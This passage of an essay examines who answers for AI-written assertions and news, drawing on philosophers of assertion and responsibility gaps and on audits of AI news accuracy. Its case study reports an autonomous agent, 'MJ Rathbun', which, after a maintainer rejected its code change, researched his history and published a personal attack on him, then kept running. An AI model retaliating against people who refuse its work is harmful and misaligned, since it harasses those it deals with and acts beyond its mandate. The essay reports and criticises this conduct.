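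In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, Miller and Freiman (2018) proposed the term "quasi-testimony" for what people learn from computers and instruments. They listed four ways machines differed from human speakers: machines were not playful or imaginative, could not easily leave the contexts they were programmed for, made different kinds of mistakes, and lacked a human being's moral worth. Chatbots now write limericks and move from tax law to football without new programming, so the points about play and context are largely outdated. The point about mistakes still partly holds, since a model can put a false quotation into an otherwise competent article. Moral worth matters most for blame, and a model does not gain it by writing more fluently.

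Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for making an assertion. The speaker's output must have the function of describing the world, and the people who deal with the speaker must be able to sanction the speaker. A model that has been through only the first stage of training does not meet the descriptive requirement. Training it further to give correct or well-sourced answers may be enough to meet that requirement, but Butlin and Viebahn think nobody can sanction the model. In their view, a sanction works only if people keep track of a speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Users can rate an answer badly and developers can train the model to avoid such answers, but none of this is bad for the model, because it has no interests of its own.

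A news reader may care less about whether an AI system suffers for its errors than about whether it stops making them. Complaints would be very valuable if each justified one reliably prevented the same error from happening again, but a single complaint does not usually change a model. Someone at the company has to notice the complaint, decide that it is right and act on it, so the reader depends on that person.

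The view that chatbots assert things has some plausibility, because people ask them questions, act on the answers and object when the answers are wrong. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, take this view seriously but also find the objections weighty, so they call chatbots "proto-assertors", which do something close to asserting. That may well be the best description, but it doesn't establish whom a misquoted professor should contact.

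Another group of philosophers holds that a chatbot speaks on somebody else's behalf, as a lawyer might for a client. Löhr quotes several of them in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*. Philip Nickel thinks it absurd to hold a computer accountable for an assertion, and places the responsibility with people or companies, "or with nobody at all". Mitchell Green and Jan Michel argue that such systems speak for the engineers who designed them. For news, the engineers seem to be the wrong people, because they have no opinion about, for example, what happened at a council meeting in Ohio, and they did not decide to print a report of it. The publisher made that decision and is therefore the more natural one to answer for the text.

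Löhr accepts this view for simple assistants such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's current Alexa, but not for more sophisticated chatbots. He imagines a future Alexa that keeps learning from its owner after it is sold. If it wrongly tells the owner that the sun is shining, Amazon did not make that claim and could not have predicted it. Amazon might have to answer for a defective product if the errors went on for months, but not for this sentence. But the owner has still been told something false and would normally expect someone to answer for it. Löhr calls this a "speech act responsibility gap". He concludes that people must either broaden the idea of responsibility to include some chatbots, which he prefers, or accept that chatbots are not really speaking.

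His argument works better for private conversations than for publishing, because a news site chooses to publish its articles, whereas nobody at Amazon chooses the remark about the weather. Even without such a choice, a company may be held responsible for particular sentences, as the Munich ruling against Google shows.

### The responsibility gap

The phrase "responsibility gap" comes from a 2004 paper by the philosopher Andreas Matthias. People normally blame someone for a bad outcome only if that person had some control over it and could have foreseen it. A machine that learns may undermine both conditions.

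Matthias's example, which Löhr quotes in full, is an elevator that analyzes the traffic in an office building and adjusts itself to reduce waiting times. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, and the company loses a lot of money. The elevator had changed its own settings since the manufacturer installed it, so the manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent what it did. Matthias concludes that nobody can justly hold the manufacturer responsible for this failure, though it may be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning.

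Some philosophers deny that this is a gap. Daniel Tigard, and separately Sebastian Köhler and colleagues, argue that such cases are often accidents for which nobody should expect to find a culprit. Others may involve ordinary carelessness, such as a company testing the machine too little or the person in charge not paying attention. The best-known example is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving Uber car killed in 2018. Many philosophers described her death as a responsibility gap, but the human safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Others may also have deserved blame, as in the case of Marco Buscaglia and "Heat Index".

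Legislators and courts can also close a gap in accountability by deciding in advance who will pay, as English libel law did for newspapers in the Artemus Jones case. Löhr points out that a law which fills a gap implies that the gap was there before. That is fair, but a reader with a complaint today will care more about who is liable now than about whether there was once a gap.

The claim that nobody could have foreseen the error is also weaker in journalism than in Matthias's building example. A publisher can predict that a model will get some sentences wrong, even if it can't predict which ones. The errors that Russell and colleagues found in AI-written newspaper articles were enough warning. An owner who publishes hundreds of articles unread has chosen to give up control over them, so lack of control is a poor excuse for their errors.

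Löhr distinguishes a true responsibility gap, where nobody is responsible, from cases where someone is responsible but nobody knows who. Most of the trouble with AI-written news is of the second kind. For example, we don't need a new theory of responsibility to find out who runs Esports Insider, because the company that runs it could simply say so.

### Four tests for a published claim

These arguments can be turned into four practical tests of source accountability. Brandom's duty to respond to challenges suggests two of them: whether readers can question someone about the claim, and whether they can inspect the grounds for it. These are separate tests because a person may reply promptly without giving any grounds.

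Neither theory of assertion deals properly with corrections. In a conversation, the listener is usually there to hear the speaker take a claim back. By the time a newspaper prints a correction, its readers have moved on, and some have passed the story to other people. Anyone assessing a published claim should therefore also ask whether a correction will reach the people it misled.

The last test is Peirce's penalty, with the added condition that it fall on someone who can prevent the next error. A penalty is much more useful when it does. Dropping a freelancer does little to improve the next newspaper supplement if the company selling it still has nobody checking it.

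| Test | Staff reporter | Invented author | Named person who adopts AI text | AI agent publishing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can readers question someone? | Yes, both the reporter and an editor | Only if the publisher comes forward | Yes | Only the software, unless its operator is known |
| Can they inspect the grounds? | Often, through notes and recordings | Rarely, since there may have been no reporting | Only if the person has checked the claims | Sometimes, through links and public records |
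| Will a correction reach those misled? | Some of them, if the outlet explains it clearly | Unlikely, because the publisher can delete the author and the article | As many as the outlet usually reaches | Only if the operator or the website acts |
| Does the cost fall on someone able to prevent the next error? | Usually | Only if the owner suffers too | Yes, if the person values their reputation | Not while the operator is anonymous |

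Having a staff reporter write an article does not guarantee that its errors will be corrected. In 2007 Scott Maier, a journalism researcher at the University of Oregon, reported that American newspapers had corrected only about 2% of the articles in which he had found factual errors with the help of the people interviewed. A vague correction can also create a new misunderstanding. When Ars Technica withdrew an article containing invented quotations attributed to Scott Shambaugh, it said that the story did not meet its standards. According to Shambaugh, some people took this to mean that the events it described had not happened. He asked the site to restore the text and say exactly what was wrong with it.

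He still thought Ars Technica's response showed the system working. On his blog, The Shamblog, he noted that the site had admitted the error, the reporter had apologised, and more than 1,300 commenters knew whom to be unhappy with.

Accountability is hardest to judge when a person adopts AI text as their own. Stanley Druckenmiller answered for his column. But a person can also adopt a text without reading it, just as people sign contracts unread. On Brandom's account, they would still owe readers a justification, and might find they had none. A real person with the output of Quartz's main byline could be easy to reach but unable to explain where a given claim came from.

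An invented author cannot have obligations to anyone, so the tests apply to the publisher. Brown Brothers Media eventually answered for its invented authors, and its owners suffered some loss. If a publisher creates another persona instead, it does not answer for the first one and its owners lose nothing.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

The Ars Technica article was about an AI agent that had published a personal attack on Shambaugh in February 2026. He is an engineer and a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. He described the events in a series of posts on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act on its own for days at a time.

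The agent had proposed a small change to make matplotlib faster. It was responding to a task labelled "Good first issue", according to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026), an outside account from February 12. Shambaugh rejected the change. He later explained that the project requires a human to be involved in new code, and that he had set this task aside for beginners. Writing up the task had taken him longer than making the change would have.

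*Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), a record on the agent's own site, lists what came next in order. The proposed code had cut a running time by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. After the rejection, the agent searched Shambaugh's past contributions and found that matplotlib had accepted a 25% improvement from him. It wrote and published what the record calls a "scathing blog post" accusing him of hypocrisy, then linked to it under the rejected change. These steps appear under "Counterattack", and the lessons listed include "Research is weaponizable".

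Some of the attack's facts could be checked, and the speed figures may well have been right. But it attributed Shambaugh's decision to ego and insecurity with no evidence beyond the rejection itself, and it left out the reason for reserving the task. The maintainers later decided that the improvement depended too much on the particular computer to be worth having, so they would not have accepted it from anyone.

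The attack persuaded people anyway. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly in places where someone had linked directly to its post. His estimate is an impression from scattered discussions, but it suggests many readers judged the dispute on the version they saw first.

### Who ran the agent?

*About MJ Rathbun*, a first-person biography on the agent's site, describes a "scientific programmer" with "profound expertise" in five programming languages but names no operator. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog traced the profile picture to Mary Jane Rathbun, an American zoologist who studied crustaceans and died in 1943. The agent had impressive credentials, like Space Daily's fake engineer, and another person's picture, like some of the authors at centraljersey.com.

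Shambaugh looked for signs of human involvement in the agent's activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agent had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that the agent was working by itself, though a person could still have instructed it earlier to retaliate against anyone who got in the way.

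The operator then came forward anonymously. A post that bb88 summarised in *Anonymous User's Two-Week Experience with OpenClaw AI Agent MJ Rathbun* contains the line "I'm not going to tell you who I am." In the account Shambaugh published, the operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs, keep a website and blog often. When the agent reported a comment from another programmer, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

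The operator denied ordering the attack and said they had not reviewed it before publication. One line of their statement reads "I did tell it what to say", though the sentences around it suggest that a "not" is missing. No outsider can confirm any of this, and the operator has an interest in playing down their part. They did not explain why they left the agent running for six days after the attack.

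Shambaugh thought that whether a human had ordered the post mattered less than people supposed. Either anonymous harassment had become very easy, or a program had, without being told to, attacked a person who stood in its way. One of his readers disagreed, arguing that people who order such attacks benefit when everyone treats the machine as independent. The reader has a point about blame, because deliberate harassment is worse than negligence, but the operator should answer for the post in either case. Even by their own account, the operator gave the program very little guidance, told it to blog often and record its dealings on GitHub, and did not review the attack before it appeared. They may not have foreseen an attack on Shambaugh, but they could have foreseen that the program would publish something unfair about somebody.

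This is therefore not a gap of the kind Matthias described. Someone was responsible, and Shambaugh could not find out who.

Of the four tests, the agent did best on the grounds for its claims. The proposed change, the rejection and Shambaugh's earlier work were all public, so a patient reader could check much of the story. Readers can't do that with many newspaper articles that use unnamed sources. The reasons for the attack were harder to inspect. An OpenClaw agent has a file that describes its personality, which both the agent and its operator can edit. Shambaugh asked for the file's history because it might show whether someone had encouraged the agent to fight back.

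Questioning the agent was easy but nearly useless, because a language model will produce a justification for almost anything, and its reply does not establish why it acted as it did. A comment from the agent's account argued that an operator is less responsible than a boss, because a human subordinate can be "corrected, retrained, or terminated". But an operator has more control than a boss, since an operator can rewrite an agent's instructions or switch it off at once. The same comment stated that the agent had deployed itself. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused and advised against reading much into it.

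The burden fell on Shambaugh, who spent hours that day writing his own version of events. He already knew how such agents worked and had time to respond, but "the next thousand people won't be ready," he wrote. The operator is not known to have faced any consequences. The companies whose models the agent used were not in a good position to intervene, because the operator had switched between several models and no company could see everything the agent was doing.

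Shambaugh wants rules that would identify AI agents, let people trace them to their owners, make operators liable, and require platforms to enforce all this. In a modest version, GitHub or a web host would privately record who runs an agent, pass on complaints, and suspend the account if nobody responded. The operator's name could stay secret until a court asked for it. This would not catch people who pretended their agent was human. Checking every account to find them would take anonymity away from many programmers who had done nothing wrong.

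### Could a measured error rate be enough?

One good reason not to put so much weight on having a responsible person is that people who ought to answer often don't. The Telegraph declined to comment on the chatbot text in its story, and newspapers rarely corrected the errors that Maier studied. A system that links every claim to a source, and whose error rate outsiders have measured, might serve readers better than a named journalist who avoids questions. The Associated Press's automated earnings reports already come close to this.

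*Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, proposes judging AI systems by their statements, because human norms against lying depend on what the speaker believed and intended, which is difficult to establish for a machine. Developers would have to build systems that avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning false statements that the system could feasibly have recognised as too likely to be false. Independent bodies would test systems before release and rule on disputed statements afterwards.

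They thought society could hold AI systems to a higher standard than people. This seems plausible, because a tester can ask a model the same question a thousand times, which would be impractical with a columnist. They also saw the danger that whoever decides what counts as true could use that power for censorship. The danger is greater for political news than for company earnings, where everyone accepts the same accounts as authoritative.

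In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study of how well AI assistants handle news. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries put questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and journalists rated about 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious problems with sources in 31%, and major inaccuracies in 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing.

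These results are from the middle of 2025, and the companies have since replaced the models, so the results are a poor guide to how accurate assistants are now. The raters also worked for organisations that compete with the assistants for an audience. Nobody gave human reporters the same test, so the 45% figure cannot show that assistants are worse than newspapers. The sourcing figure is still a reason to be cautious about the argument from citations, because a system whose citations usually failed to support its claims would look more accountable than it was. A link only helps if the linked page supports the claim, and part of James Keene's complaint against Google is that one such page did not.

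Suppose the citations work and the error rate is low. An outlet publishes 10,000 AI-written articles in a year, and an auditor checks 200 of them at random and finds four with a false claim. The best estimate is that 2% of the articles, or about 200, contain one, although the sample is so small that the true number could be anywhere from roughly 50 to 500. This estimate helps readers decide whether to trust the outlet, but the audit identifies only four of the articles with false claims. Someone still has to deal with the others as complaints come in, and the low error rate does not help a builder whom one of those articles falsely accuses of bribery.

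Reliability is a property of many claims taken together, so an auditor can estimate it from a sample. Responsibility applies to each claim, and somebody has to accept it or have a court impose it. A source can have either without the other. A well-tested weather model may predict tomorrow's temperature better than any presenter, and people can sensibly rely on it as they would on a thermometer, which in Moran's terms means using it as evidence. Druckenmiller took full responsibility for his column, but he may still be wrong about the bond market.

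How much accuracy and accountability each matter depends on what is at stake. Few people need someone to blame for a temperature forecast that was two degrees off. But if a report wrongly says that a named person took a bribe, that person needs somebody to look at the evidence again, withdraw the claim and tell the readers. A low error rate makes such corrections less frequent, but a person still has to make them.

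An outlet could reasonably let AI draft its articles, record the source of every claim, pay for regular audits, publish the results, and name an editor to handle complaints. Such an outlet could do better on all four tests than a newspaper whose reporters don't return calls. It would have to repeat the audit whenever it changed models, because one model's error rate is weak evidence of the next one's. The editor would decide whether the error rate was low enough to keep publishing.

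The system could also write the editor's apologies, but it could not make them meaningful. MJ Rathbun posted an apology to Shambaugh and then kept submitting code to other projects.
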